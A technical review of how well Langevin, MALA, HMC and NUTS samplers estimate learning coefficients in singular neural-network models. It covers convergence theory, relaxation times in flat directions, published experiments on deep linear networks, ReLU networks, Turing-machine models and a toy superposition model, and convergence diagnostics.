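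A Langevin chain that starts at the minimum may take impractically long to blow up. With U(w) = w⁴ and ε = 0.01, the unstable region begins at |w| = 10, which is 100 standard deviations of a single step's noise. In a singular model, the chain can reach an unstable region more easily by moving along a valley where the loss is flat. One example is the loss x²y² with nβ = 8,686, a localising prior with γ = 1 centred at the origin, and ε = 5×10⁻⁷, the step size that Lau and colleagues used for their smallest networks. ULA then becomes unstable in the narrow direction at |x| = 21.5. Along the valley, only the prior keeps the chain from reaching that point, where the prior density is e^(−230) times its value at w*.

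Several known remedies do not require an acceptance step. For example, Milstein and Tretyakov discard every path that leaves a sufficiently large sphere, which restores convergence of the averages as the step size shrinks. Lau and colleagues did something similar when they removed diverged ResNet18 chains by hand.

### Why deep linear networks violate the assumptions

Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that the squared loss of an N-layer deep linear network (DLN) is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. The network computes Wx, where W = W_N ⋯ W₁. Each entry of W is a sum of products of N weights, one from each layer, so it has degree N. Squaring the difference between Wx and the target doubles the degree.

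The terms of degree 2N could in principle cancel when summed over the data. Hitchcock and Hoogland rule this out by noting that a cancellation would require the inputs to satisfy a polynomial equation, which has probability zero if the inputs have a density. There is also a quicker way to see it. Multiply all the weights by s. The leading term of the loss becomes

s^(2N) · (1/n) Σ ‖WX_i‖²,

which is a sum of squares and is positive unless W sends every input to zero.

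Along such a ray the gradient grows as s^(2N−1), which is linear for one layer and cubic for two. The deepest networks in Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments have 40 layers, which makes the exponent 79.

Two kinds of assumption in the convergence theorems then fail. The first is a global Lipschitz condition,

‖∇U(w₁) − ∇U(w₂)‖ ≤ α‖w₁ − w₂‖,

which allows the gradient to grow at most linearly. The second, which Teh and colleagues used for SGLD, requires a function V ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives such that

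‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇U(w)‖² ≤ C·V(w).

Bounded second derivatives mean that V grows at most quadratically. The left-hand side grows as s^(4N−2), so the inequality can hold only for N = 1, which is also the only case in which the minimum is non-degenerate.

The lemma shows that the guarantees don't apply, which is weaker than showing that SGLD fails. The theorem of Hutzenthaler and colleagues covers only one-dimensional processes, though Hitchcock and Hoogland read it as a strong negative result for ULA on these models. In a DLN, the gradient grows steeply along some rays and stays almost zero along others. The overshoot that causes divergence in one dimension also occurs on the diagonal x = y of the loss x²y², so long-run divergence is plausible, but the theorem predicts very little about a run of 10,000 steps.

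### What the acceptance step changes

MALA and HMC can't blow up in this way, because they reject the overshooting proposals. What they can lose is speed. A chain converges geometrically, or is geometrically ergodic, if there is a ρ < 1 and a finite M(w) such that

‖Pⁿ(w, ·) − π‖ ≤ M(w) ρⁿ

for almost every starting point w. Here Pⁿ(w, ·) is the distribution of the chain n steps after starting at w, and the left-hand side is the total variation distance, which is proportional to the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The start may cost extra time through M(w), but the rate ρ has to be the same everywhere. For chains that satisfy detailed balance, geometric convergence also guarantees a central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars on an average.

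In the earlier example U(w) = w⁴, a MALA chain with ε = 0.01 that starts at w = 20 proposes a move to near −140, where U is about 384 million instead of 160,000, so MALA rejects it. Nearly every later proposal also lands near −140, so the chain stays at 20 for longer than any computer could run it. The wait grows without limit as the starting point moves further out, so no single ρ holds for all starting points. Roberts and Tweedie proved that, in general, a Metropolis-Hastings chain is not geometrically ergodic if its rejection probability comes arbitrarily close to 1.

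Livingstone, Betancourt and colleagues (2016), in *On the Geometric Ergodicity of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, extended this to HMC. If the gradient grows faster than linearly, far enough out each leapfrog step at least doubles the distance from the centre, and the acceptance probability goes to zero. For densities proportional to exp(−α|w|^b) in one dimension, HMC converges geometrically only when b is between 1 and 2 (with a small enough step at b = 2). Roberts and Tweedie had found the same limits for MALA. Taking more leapfrog steps can speed up a chain but doesn't change whether it converges geometrically. Adapting the trajectory length to the position, as NUTS does, doesn't restore geometric convergence for b > 2 with an ordinary leapfrog integrator either.

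The HMC theorem does not apply directly to a DLN, because it requires the gradient to grow faster than linearly in every direction. In a flat valley the gradient comes only from the localising prior and grows linearly. But by Roberts and Tweedie's rule, a chain is not geometrically ergodic if its rejection probability tends to 1 in even one region. For x²y² with a localising prior, MALA's overshoot on the diagonal grows as the cube of the distance from the origin, and its rejection probability there tends to 1, so MALA is not geometrically ergodic even on this very small singular model.

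### Starting at the minimum

An LLC chain starts at w*, where U is low, and has almost no chance of reaching the places where it would get stuck. Bou-Rabee, Hairer and Vanden-Eijnden (2010), in *Non-asymptotic mixing of the MALA algorithm*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For every start with U below a fixed level, the distance to π after k units of simulated time is at most

C ( ρ^k + exp(−c/ε^(1/4)) ).

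The first term falls geometrically with k, at about the speed of the exact Langevin diffusion. The second doesn't fall with k, because it accounts for the small chance that the chain gets stuck. It does shrink extremely fast as the step size is reduced. Without an acceptance step, one would expect an error of order ε instead.

The theorem gives no numerical values for C, c and ρ, and two of its assumptions fail for x²y² with a localising prior. It requires U to grow faster than quadratically in every direction, but along the axes U grows only as γx²/2. It also requires the curvature of U to be bounded below, but at points on the diagonal, the curvature perpendicular to it is about −2nβx², which has no lower bound. The result suggests that the tails are harmless for a corrected chain started at w*, but does not prove this for singular models. Even if the bound held, ρ would depend on how fast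 the exact diffusion moves along the valleys, where LLC chains are slow.

### The time to cross a flat direction

In a direction where the loss is exactly flat, only the localising prior acts, so U(w) = γw²/2 with w* at zero. A Langevin step becomes

w′ = (1 − εγ/2) w + √ε z.

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − εγ/2 of the current position, so the memory of the start falls by a factor of e in about

2/(εγ) steps.

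This is the relaxation time in that direction. For a chain that starts at w* and runs for T steps, the spread (the standard deviation across repeated runs) is

√( (1 − e^(−εγT)) / γ ),

or about √(εT) if T is much shorter than the relaxation time. A converged chain has spread 1/√γ.

Lau and colleagues ran their chains for 10,000 steps on DLNs of about 1,000 parameters, but the relaxation time at their settings (ε = 5×10⁻⁷ and γ = 1) is 4 million steps. In 10,000 steps, the chain drifts about 0.07 from w* in each flat direction, compared with 1 under the prior. The table applies the same formulas to their other published settings.

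| Model | ε | γ | Steps run | Relaxation time | Spread reached | Spread if converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLN, 1,000 to 10,000 parameters | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10,000 | 4 million | 0.07 | 1 |
| DLN, 100,000 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 50,000 | 20 million | 0.07 | 1 |
| DLN, 1 million | 5×10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | 40 million | 0.05 | 1 |
| DLN, 10 to 100 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 1 | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.03 | 1 |
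| ResNet18 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 3,000 | 10 million | 0.02 | 1 |
| ReLU network, 1.9 million | 1×10⁻⁵ | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Transformer, 3.4 million | 1×10⁻³ | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the transformer's chains were long enough to converge along flat directions. The DLN chains covered between 0.05% and 0.25% of one relaxation time. Lau and colleagues note that larger models tend to need smaller steps for numerical stability, and so more of them, but the number of steps they ran did not grow nearly as fast as the relaxation time.

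An acceptance step doesn't help here. MALA makes the same moves as ULA, so its relaxation time is at least as long. HMC does much better. Its stability limit is the same, with h = √ε, so ε = 5×10⁻⁷ corresponds to h = 0.00071. In a flat direction the puck oscillates with period 2π/√γ, and after a quarter of a period its position depends only on the momentum drawn at the start. The new point is then fully independent of the old one. A quarter period takes

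(π/2)/√(εγ) ≈ 2,200 leapfrog steps,

each with one full-batch gradient, compared with 4 million steps for Langevin.

### Does the calculation survive its assumptions?

The HMC calculation assumes that HMC can use MALA's step size over a much longer trajectory. If 1,000 directions share the sharpest curvature and the step size gives MALA an acceptance rate of 0.9, the leapfrog energy error for long trajectories averages about 0.16. This lowers the acceptance rate only to about 0.78. With a million such directions, the acceptance rate would fall to about 0.38, and HMC would need somewhat smaller steps.

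Using minibatches doesn't shorten the relaxation time either, at least where a valley in the loss is flat because of a symmetry of the network. Moving along the valley doesn't change the network's output for any input, so each data point's gradient is zero in that direction, and so is the minibatch noise.

Real valleys are often curved, like the hyperbola ab = 1 of the model abx with a true slope of 1. With nβ = 8,686 and standardised inputs, the standard deviation across the valley at (1, 1) is 0.0054. After a chain drifts 0.07 along the tangent, the gap between the tangent and the hyperbola is 0.0018, a third of that standard deviation, so the straight-line calculation is accurate for the short chain. At a distance of 1, the gap is dozens of standard deviations. A chain that travels that far has to follow the curve, and the valley narrows away from (1, 1). The figure of 2,200 gradients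 for HMC is therefore optimistic, but 4 million steps is still a reasonable order of magnitude for Langevin.

Known theorems give similar numbers. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (Qin, 2026) summarises and extends the rates for targets in which the curvature of U lies between two positive constants everywhere. If κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, MALA needs on the order of κ√d steps, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 5×10⁻⁷ and εa = 0.1, as in the example with 1,000 directions, the largest curvature a is 200,000. If the smallest curvature is γ = 1, then κ is also 200,000 and κ√d is about 6 million.

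That rate also assumes a warm start, a starting distribution whose density is everywhere at most a moderate multiple of the target's. A single point such as w* is not a warm start, and even a narrow Gaussian around the minimum can exceed the target's density by a factor of κ^(d/2). From that Gaussian, the bound Qin cites is of order max(κd, κ^(3/2)√d) times a logarithm. In the example this is about 3 billion steps, although this upper bound may be far from tight.

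Qin also found that for any fixed step size ε, there are targets on which the variance of an average is at least about κd/log(κd) times that of independent draws. Drawing a new step size uniformly from an interval before each MALA step reduces this worst-case factor to about κ√d, up to logarithmic factors, with essentially no extra computation. Singular posteriors are not log-concave, so none of these rates is guaranteed for them.

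### Which directions a short chain measures

An exactly flat direction adds nothing to the loss, so failing to explore it need not spoil the estimate. Near a smooth valley of constant cross-section, each steep direction contributes ½ to the estimate wherever the chain is along the valley. This probably explains much of SGLD's success on DLNs, where, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, learning coefficients equal half the local codimension (roughly, half the number of steep directions). They add that other singular models can be more degenerate.

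Chains converge slowly in directions that are nearly flat. Counting only the loss, a quadratic direction of U with curvature a has a relaxation time of about 2/(εa), so 10,000 steps at ε = 5×10⁻⁷ suffice only if a is well above 400. After such a run, a direction with a = 20 contributes about 0.05 to the estimate instead of 0.48. For a quartic loss w⁴ with nβ = 8,686, the converged spread is 0.06, which the chain can reach in roughly 7,000 steps. For w⁸, the spread is 0.18, which would take about 65,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the w⁸ direction contributes about 0.0006 instead of 0.125.

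Short chains therefore tend to underestimate the LLC where the loss rises very slowly. Lau and colleagues warn about this and recommend running the chain until the loss trace is flat. They add that extra steps take time but don't reduce accuracy. That holds if the chain stays in the neighbourhood of interest, but with γ = 1 it often stays there because it is short.

### Chain length as a hidden localiser

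For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the LLC is ½ at w* = (0, 1) and ¼ on the line w₂ = 0. When a chain starts at w* with nβ = 8,686, γ = 1 and ε = 5×10⁻⁷, the steep direction relaxes in about 230 steps and the loss trace then flattens. After 10,000 steps, the chain has moved only about 0.07 along the valley w₁ = 0, and its estimate is close to ½, the correct local value.

The converged distribution is very different. It can be integrated numerically because w₁ is Gaussian given w₂. About 93% of the probability lies at |w₂| < 0.5, near the more degenerate axis, and the expected estimate is 0.24. A Langevin chain would begin to reach this region after roughly a million steps, long after the loss trace first went flat. HMC could reach it within a few trajectories. In this example, the LLC at w* comes from the chain that fails to converge, because the better sampler moves to a different part of the valley system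 and estimates the LLC there.

A stronger prior would fix this example, because at γ = 20 a converged chain stays on the arm that contains w* and returns 0.50. The problem is worse in high dimensions, where displacements in many flat directions add up. If all layers of an N-layer DLN have width H, the loss depends on the NH² weights only through one H × H matrix, so at most 1/N of the directions at a minimum can be steep. In a ten-layer network, at least 90% of directions are therefore flat to second order.

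With γ = 1 and most of the d directions flat, a converged chain would range over a distance of order √d from w*. Lau and colleagues drew the entries of w* from a standard Gaussian before lowering the rank of about half the matrices, so w* is also at a distance of order √d from the origin. A converged chain would typically be about as far from w* as w* is from a network with all weights zero. Their chains travelled between 3% and 7% of that distance. Many flat directions bend or end before a distance of 1, which may reduce a converged chain's range, but the region would still be hard to call local.

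The theorem behind the estimator, as Hitchcock and Hoogland state it, concerns a bounded neighbourhood of w* in which no point has lower loss and no point of equal loss has a lower LLC. A Gaussian prior has no boundary, so a converged chain can give a large share of the probability to a more degenerate minimum anywhere within the prior's reach, as in the example.

### The open question of effective support

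Hitchcock and Hoogland call the region that a chain covers in practice its effective support, and they regard what determines it as a central open problem. It may be feasible to prove convergence for bounded parameter spaces, but such proofs would not explain the experiments, in which nothing confines the chain to a bounded set.

The relaxation calculation suggests that, in flat directions, the effective support of a short Langevin chain with step size ε and T steps has a radius of about √(εT) per direction, and that γ hardly matters. If this is right, quadrupling the number of steps should double the radius, and changing γ from 1 to 0.1 should have almost no effect on the DLN estimates. The calculation leaves out curved valleys and places where valleys cross, so it doesn't describe the support near the most degenerate points.

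It also gives a way to compare samplers fairly. Using the same γ for HMC and a short SGLD chain does not ensure that they sample the same region, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Setting HMC's prior width to 0.07, or γ = 1/(εT) = 200, makes it sample about the same region as the 10,000-step chain. A quarter period then takes about 160 leapfrog steps. This prior also suppresses weakly curved directions much as stopping early does. A direction with a = 20 contributes 0.045 under this prior and 0.048 in the short chain.

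## What have HMC and NUTS found in small singular models?

In a model with a few dozen parameters, full-batch gradients take little computation, so researchers can start a corrected sampler at random points and try to cover the whole posterior. They have done this for mixture models, small neural networks and a simulated Turing machine. They used no localising prior, so they were estimating the global learning coefficient, λ. Where λ or a bound on it is known from theory, some estimates agree with it to within a few percent and others are off by a factor of ten or more.

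### A known λ as a test of the sampler

Most convergence checks compare a chain with itself or with other chains, but a model whose λ is known provides an outside standard. Imai quotes a 2018 textbook in which Watanabe recommends λ as an index of how accurately a Markov chain approximates a singular posterior. Murfet and colleagues similarly propose that small networks with known coefficients become standard benchmarks for any method claimed to approximate a neural network's posterior.

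Imai's HMC runs on the mixture of two Gaussians passed this test, with an average estimate within 2% of λ = 0.75 at 1,000 data points. He does not directly report how well the chains mixed, but we can infer it from the spread of his estimates. When he used Watanabe's two-temperature estimator with one β only 10% above the other, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.887. The randomness of the dataset mostly cancels between such close temperatures, so nearly all of that spread must be Monte Carlo error, which implies an effective sample size of about 200 per chain. At that size, Monte Carlo error alone could account for the standard deviation of 0.14 in his variance-based estimates. This would explain why their spread hardly shrank as the datasets grew.

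Imai's second test was reduced rank regression, a two-layer linear network. He used a plain Metropolis-Hastings sampler instead of HMC, with 100 simulated datasets per case (the paper gives their size as both 2,000 and 10,000 points). The exact coefficients of the 15 cases run from 5.5 to 17.5, and the largest error was 2.3%, an estimate of 14.65 for a true value of 15. All ten estimates for models with more rank than the data required were too low, by 0.08 to 0.35. Multiplicity above 1 biases estimates in this direction and may explain part of the shortfall.

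The third test, on mixtures of binomial distributions, went less well. Imai ran HMC on 100 datasets of 10,000 points per case. The exact λ is unknown, but he lists two upper bounds and notes that most estimates lie between them, which means that most exceed the tighter bound and are too high. For three components fitted to data from one, the estimate was 1.29 and the tighter bound is 1. For four components, the estimate was 1.66 and the bound is 1.25. Imai's prior is flat over the infinite range of each component's log-odds, which may have let surplus components move far from the data. Poor mixing could also be the cause, and he gives no chain lengths or diagnostics that would distinguish between the two explanations.

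### Two-layer ReLU networks

Murfet and colleagues applied NUTS to a network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. The data came from networks of the same form with 3, 4 or 5 active hidden units. Each dataset had 1,000 points, and the prior was Gaussian with standard deviation 50. They ran the sampler at five inverse temperatures β centred on 1/log(20,000), dropping the first 1,000 steps and keeping 20,000 samples at each. They then fitted a line to the average total loss against 1/β and used its slope as their estimate of λ. They repeated the experiment with SiLU units, a smooth approximation to ReLU, because the theory assumes an analytic loss.

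For the ReLU network, counting constraints gives the true learning coefficients. The target function has m creases, which are straight lines where a unit switches on. A network can reproduce the function only if it has a unit on every crease. This fixes three combinations of that unit's four weights and leaves the fourth free, because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU units. The output bias is also fixed. The creases lie on different lines, so an error in one can't cancel an error in another, and the loss is quadratic in 3m + 1 directions. Surplus units can switch off, in which case they add no constraints. Therefore λ = (3m + 1)/2.

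| Active units m | λ for ReLU | NUTS estimate, ReLU | NUTS estimate, SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.555 | 0.556 |

Murfet and colleagues also give 8 as the value to expect for m = 5 if the loss were quadratic away from the set of true parameters. They concluded from the low estimate that the loss is not quadratic there. They also took the rise in the estimates with m as confirmation that more complicated targets have larger coefficients, but the total rise is 0.03, and the standard deviations they report are mostly between 0.02 and 0.03.

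The estimates are better explained if the chains stayed where every hidden unit was switched off over the whole range of inputs. The network's output would then be constant, and only its bias would affect the loss. That single quadratic direction would contribute ½, and all six estimates are close to ½.

NUTS may have been sampling correctly. With 1,000 data points and β near 0.1, nβ is only about 100. For m = 5, the best constant function has a loss about 0.07 above the minimum, which lowers the tempered posterior density by a factor of roughly e⁷, or 1,100. To match the target, the network must tune 15 more combinations of weights, each of which could vary over a range of about 100 under the prior. A rough integration gives the region near the true function less than a billionth of the probability of the region where all units are off. If so, a perfect sampler would also return about ½,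 because the dataset is small and the prior is wide.

In a second experiment, Murfet and colleagues froze the early layers of a trained network and ran NUTS over either the last layer (9 parameters) or the last two (18). They kept 1,000 samples per run and estimated λ as the slope of the prediction error against 1/n, averaged over 30 datasets. Sampling two layers is closer to full Bayesian inference and should predict better. But with one hidden layer in the frozen part and linear final layers, sampling two layers gave a slope of 9.7, worse than the 6.4 from sampling one. Murfet and colleagues suggest that NUTS has more trouble with the singular two-layer posterior. In the other three architectures, sampling two layers did as well or better. When the frozen weights came from minibatch training, however, it did worse in at least three of the four architectures. The frozen layers also contribute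 errors, so these slopes do not isolate the sampler's error.

### Program synthesis

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, estimated λ for a different kind of singular model, one built from a Turing machine. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. The paper replaces each entry in the table with a probability distribution, which makes the machine's output a smooth function of the probabilities. These probabilities are the model's parameters, and the learning task is to find a machine that gives the right answers on example strings.

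Their first task was to detect whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The model has 30 parameters. They ran NUTS on four datasets of 200 strings, with 1,000 burn-in steps, 20,000 samples and a target acceptance rate of 0.8, and again took the slope over five temperatures. The table gives the estimates, with standard deviations in brackets, for two choices of the central temperature 1/β.

| Longest string | 1/β near log 500 | 1/β near log 1,000 |
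|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.1 (3.5) | 6.5 (2.1) |
| 8 | 4.6 (1.2) | 4.4 (1.1) |
| 9 | 5.3 (2.4) | 4.0 (1.9) |
| 10 | 3.2 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.0) |

Clift and colleagues found a family of perfect machines with 14 free parameters, inferred that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8, and described the estimates as consistent with this bound. But the factor ½ assumes that the loss rises quadratically away from the family. In this task, every perfect machine lies on the boundary of the parameter space, where some probabilities are zero. If one of these probabilities rises to x, the machine errs with probability proportional to x, so the loss can rise linearly. For a loss equal to x with x ≥ 0, V(ε) = ε, so the exponent is 1 rather than ½. The argument therefore shows only that λ ≤ 16, which the estimates easily satisfy.

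The trend in the table is a stricter test. Allowing longer strings adds inputs and keeps the old ones, though each old input appears less often. Any machine with a low loss on the larger set must also have a low loss on the smaller one, so λ cannot fall as the maximum length grows. The estimates fell by about half, so they must reflect something other than λ, either because the chains mixed badly or because nβ was only about 30.

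The second task was to check whether a string contains as many As as Bs. This model has 240 parameters, and Clift and colleagues used three datasets of 100 strings, 500 burn-in steps and 2,000 samples. The estimates also fell slightly with maximum length, from 4.4 at length 5 to 4.0 at 6 and 3.9 at 7. A regular model of the same size would have a learning coefficient of 120. Clift and colleagues say they wanted rough estimates with little computation, and that accurate ones would need much longer chains.

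### Phase changes in the posterior

Corrected samplers have been more informative about where the posterior concentrates. Its mass can shift between regions when the data change. These shifts are called phase transitions, and singular learning theory predicts when they should happen.

Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, summarises a master's thesis from October 2021 that used HMC to find such transitions in two-layer ReLU networks. In one experiment, the model had two hidden units and nine parameters, and the true function also used two units. Carroll rotated the true units towards each other until a single unit could produce the same function. The model could then fit the function with either one unit switched off or both active. Almost all the samples had one unit off, a configuration that needs only five parameters. Earlier in the rotation, this configuration fitted worse, and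 the posterior switched to it abruptly once the difference in fit was small enough.

In another experiment, three units gave the same function whether they faced inwards or outwards. Rescaling one of the true units removed this equivalence, and the inward configuration gradually disappeared from the posterior.

Each posterior combined four NUTS trials of 20,000 samples. The experiments counted samples in each configuration and did not estimate λ. The prior was a standard Gaussian. With wider priors, the chains could become unstable and return samples with very high loss. This is a reason to be cautious about the prior standard deviation of 50 in Murfet and colleagues' experiment.

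Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared where a transition occurs with a numerical prediction. Their network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. It has 18 parameters, and one can draw its weights as six arrows in a plane, one per input. In the best known solution, called the 6-gon, the arrows form a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

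The theory assigns each configuration a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight:

F = nL + λ log n + c.

L is the configuration's loss, λ is its local learning coefficient and c is a constant. The configuration with the lowest F dominates the posterior. The 5-gon has L = 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the 6-gon has L = 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The 5-gon dominates when there are few data points because its λ is smaller, and the 6-gon dominates when there are many because its loss is lower. Chen and colleagues approximated the difference in c by the effect of the prior, 2.75 in favour of the 5-gon, and predicted a transition at n = 601.

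Chen and colleagues generated ten datasets for each sample size and ran six NUTS chains on each dataset from random starts, with 5,000 iterations after 500 of burn-in. They kept every tenth sample. The 5-gon held most of the posterior mass at n = 500 and the 6-gon did at n = 700, and the crossover occurred between 600 and 700. Below n = 400, many samples were not close to any known configuration, so they advise against reading much into the agreement there.

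The location of the transition indirectly measures a difference in λ. If the losses and the constant are right, a crossover between 600 and 700 implies a difference between 1.50 and 1.78, compared with the exact 1.5. Without the constant, the predicted crossover would be about 445, and an error of 1 in the constant would change the inferred difference by about 0.15. The match also suggests that the sampler used the loss as published, because the extra factor of ½ in the paper's formula for the likelihood would move the predicted crossover to about 1,300.

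NUTS failed at larger sample sizes. At n = 4,000, most chains started near a variant called the 5⁺-gon, in which the ignored input has a positive bias, and rarely left it. The share of 6-gons depended mainly on how many chains had started near one. The 6-gon's total loss is lower by 4,000 × 0.0136 ≈ 54, so a perfect sampler would almost never return a 5⁺-gon. The acceptance step doesn't help a chain cross the region of high loss between two configurations.

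Comparing the estimate with a known λ would not have revealed this failure. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon both have a local learning coefficient of 8.5, so a chain trapped near either one would give the same slope. This check can therefore miss a chain that samples the wrong region well, although it can detect poor sampling within a region.

### Which coefficient does a global chain measure?

A sampler with random starts and no localising prior estimates the global λ if there is enough data and the chain mixes. With limited data, it estimates the coefficient of whichever configuration dominates the posterior at that sample size. In the superposition model with n = 500, that coefficient would be about 7, the value for the 5-gon, although the lowest-loss configuration has a coefficient of 8.5.

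The tempering in Watanabe's estimator makes this discrepancy larger. At inverse temperature β, the free energy contains nβL + λ log(nβ), so the posterior behaves roughly as if it had nβ data points. With n = 1,000 the ordinary posterior favours the 6-gon, but nβ = 1,000/log(1,000) is about 145, where the theory predicts that simpler configurations with four main arrows dominate. The tempered posterior should favour the 6-gon only when n/log n passes 601, at about 5,100 data points.

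The same effect probably explains the estimates near ½ for the ReLU networks, where the dominant configuration was a constant function. These estimates are global in that no starting point was privileged, but they still describe one region of parameter space, and which region that is depends on the amount of data and the prior.

This limits how far one can compare such estimates with the LLC of a trained network. The region around w* may hold a negligible share of the full posterior, so a localised chain and a long NUTS run from random starts could give very different values and both be correct.

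### Convergence checks

The standard check for several chains is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. For chains of length N,

R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + B/W ),

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If all the chains sample the same distribution, B is small and R-hat is close to 1. A common rule requires it to be below 1.01.

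When estimating λ in a singular model, the relevant quantity to monitor is the total loss nL_n. Two chains can contain the same network with its hidden units in a different order, which would make R-hat large for an individual weight even though the losses have the same distribution.

Suppose, at n = 4,000 in the superposition model, one chain stays near the 6-gon and five stay near the 5⁺-gon. The average total losses of the two groups differ by about 54, and the variance within each chain is about λ = 8.5. R-hat would be about 7.7, a clear warning. If all six chains had started near the 5⁺-gon, R-hat would be close to 1.

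Effective sample size measures a different kind of error. Since the variance of nβL_n is about λ, the one-temperature estimator has a Monte Carlo standard error of

√(λ / effective sample size).

For λ = 8, an error of 0.1 requires an effective sample size of 800. An estimator that uses the slope between nearby temperatures needs far more, as the spread of Imai's estimates shows. Neither effective sample size nor R-hat can reveal regions that no chain has visited.

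None of the four studies that estimated λ or phase occupancy by sampling with known settings reports R-hat, effective sample size or the number of divergent transitions. Murfet and colleagues and Clift and colleagues both report the spread between datasets. They also report R², which measures how closely the average losses follow a straight line against 1/β, and which was between 0.95 and 0.99 in both studies. But a chain confined to the constant functions would also produce a straight line, with slope ½, so a high R² doesn't confirm that the slope is correct.

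Chen and colleagues made the most thorough checks. They plotted the loss along every chain and coloured each sample by its configuration. Chains that sample well should all visit the same configurations, so this is an informal version of R-hat. The plots showed no problems at the sample sizes used for the main result, but they did show the failure at n = 4,000.

Simulated data allow a further check of convergence. If one draws the true weights from the prior and then generates data from them, the true weights are an exact draw from the ordinary posterior. A chain that starts there is already in equilibrium, and a chain that starts at random should settle at the same average loss. If their average losses remain different, at least one chain has not converged. The argument holds only at β = 1, so it does not directly validate the tempered chains used to estimate λ.

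In *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) studied a setting where one network learns from labels generated by another. They added noise before and after every activation, which lets a Gibbs sampler update the variables in turn. On small models, the Gibbs sampler performed about as well as HMC and MALA, with both real and synthetic data. A 2025 research report from the University of the Witwatersrand, *Comparison of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Variants in Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared HMC, NUTS and a stochastic-gradient form of HMC on predicting California house prices.

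Good predictions are easier to get than an accurate estimate of λ. With 1,000 data points, an error of 0.005 in the average loss would hardly affect a network's predictions, but it would change λ̂ by 0.7.

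## Do corrected and uncorrected samplers give the same estimates?

Only one published experiment appears to have compared LLC estimates from a corrected and an uncorrected sampler on the same singular model. The estimates agreed, and the uncorrected sampler was much faster. Furman and Lau (2024) first reported the experiment in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, and Lau and colleagues included it in the 2025 version of their paper. The other evidence about accuracy comes from uncorrected samplers on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known from theory.

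### MALA against SGLD

The experiment used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs. It has 800 weights, or 850 parameters if the units have biases. Furman and Lau drew a weight vector w* from a normal distribution and inputs from a uniform one. The labels were the network's outputs at w*, without added noise. The dataset size n ranged from 100 to 100,000. SGLD computed its gradients on minibatches of 32, and MALA used all n points. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and estimated the LLC at w*.

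Furman and Lau report that SGLD and MALA "agree almost exactly". SGLD took far less computing time, and its advantage grew with n, because MALA processes about three times as many points per step as SGLD at n = 100 and about 3,100 times as many at n = 100,000. Both papers plot the estimates, but neither lists the chain length or MALA's acceptance rate among its settings.

### Why the samplers may have agreed

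The labels were noiseless, as in Lau and colleagues' DLN tests, so minibatch noise was small near w*. For a linear layer with 20 Gaussian inputs and minibatches of 32, the bias formula for noiseless data gives a bias for SGLD about 1.7 times that of ULA. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of minibatch noise on ordinary data.

It also had little chance of detecting discretisation error at small n. The step size stayed at 10⁻⁵ while nβ grew 400-fold, from 22 at n = 100 to 8,686 at n = 100,000. A Langevin step is stable only if the step size times the curvature of the negative log posterior is below 4. Since SGLD ran successfully at n = 100,000, the loss can't have had a curvature much above 46 in any direction. This product was therefore at most about 0.01 at n = 100. Even if all 850 directions had that much curvature, MALA would have accepted about 99.7% of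 its proposals, making it effectively the same as ULA, and ULA's bias would have been 0.25%. The agreement at n = 100,000 is more informative, because it suggests that discretisation error was small there too.

Comparing the two samplers would not reveal an error they share. Suppose the chains had 10,000 steps, as in Lau and colleagues' smaller DLN runs. At n = 100, a direction in which the loss has curvature 0.1 would contribute about 0.09 to either estimate by the end of the run, while a converged chain would give 0.34. At n = 100,000, the chains would converge quickly in that direction and it would contribute 0.50, so both samplers would show the same spurious rise with n.

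This argument depends on which step-size convention the MALA code used. The MALA formula printed in both papers has noise of variance 2ε and a gradient step of size ε, both twice the SGLD values. If the code followed that formula, each MALA step covered twice as much simulated time as an SGLD step with the same ε. An unconverged direction would then have contributed more to MALA's estimate (0.16 instead of 0.09 in the example), so close agreement would be evidence against short chains. If the code used the SGLD convention, the agreement is not evidence about chain length either way.

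The exact LLC is also unknown, so the estimates could not be compared with it. Each of the 40 hidden units has a scaling symmetry, which leaves at most 810 steep directions if the network has biases and 760 if it doesn't. The LLC is at most half that number, 405 or 380. Furman and Lau acknowledge that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians derive more exact coefficients.

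### The same experiment with noisy labels

Adding label noise should make the samplers disagree. If the labels have Gaussian noise and the loss is the matching negative log-likelihood, minibatch noise adds nβ/m times as much bias as discretisation, where m is the minibatch size. With m = 32, this ratio is 0.7 at n = 100 and 271 at n = 100,000. The table shows the contribution of one direction in which the loss has curvature 1, at the published step size. The calculation assumes converged chains and omits the localising prior.

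| n | SGLD | ULA | MALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.52 | 0.511 | 0.5 |

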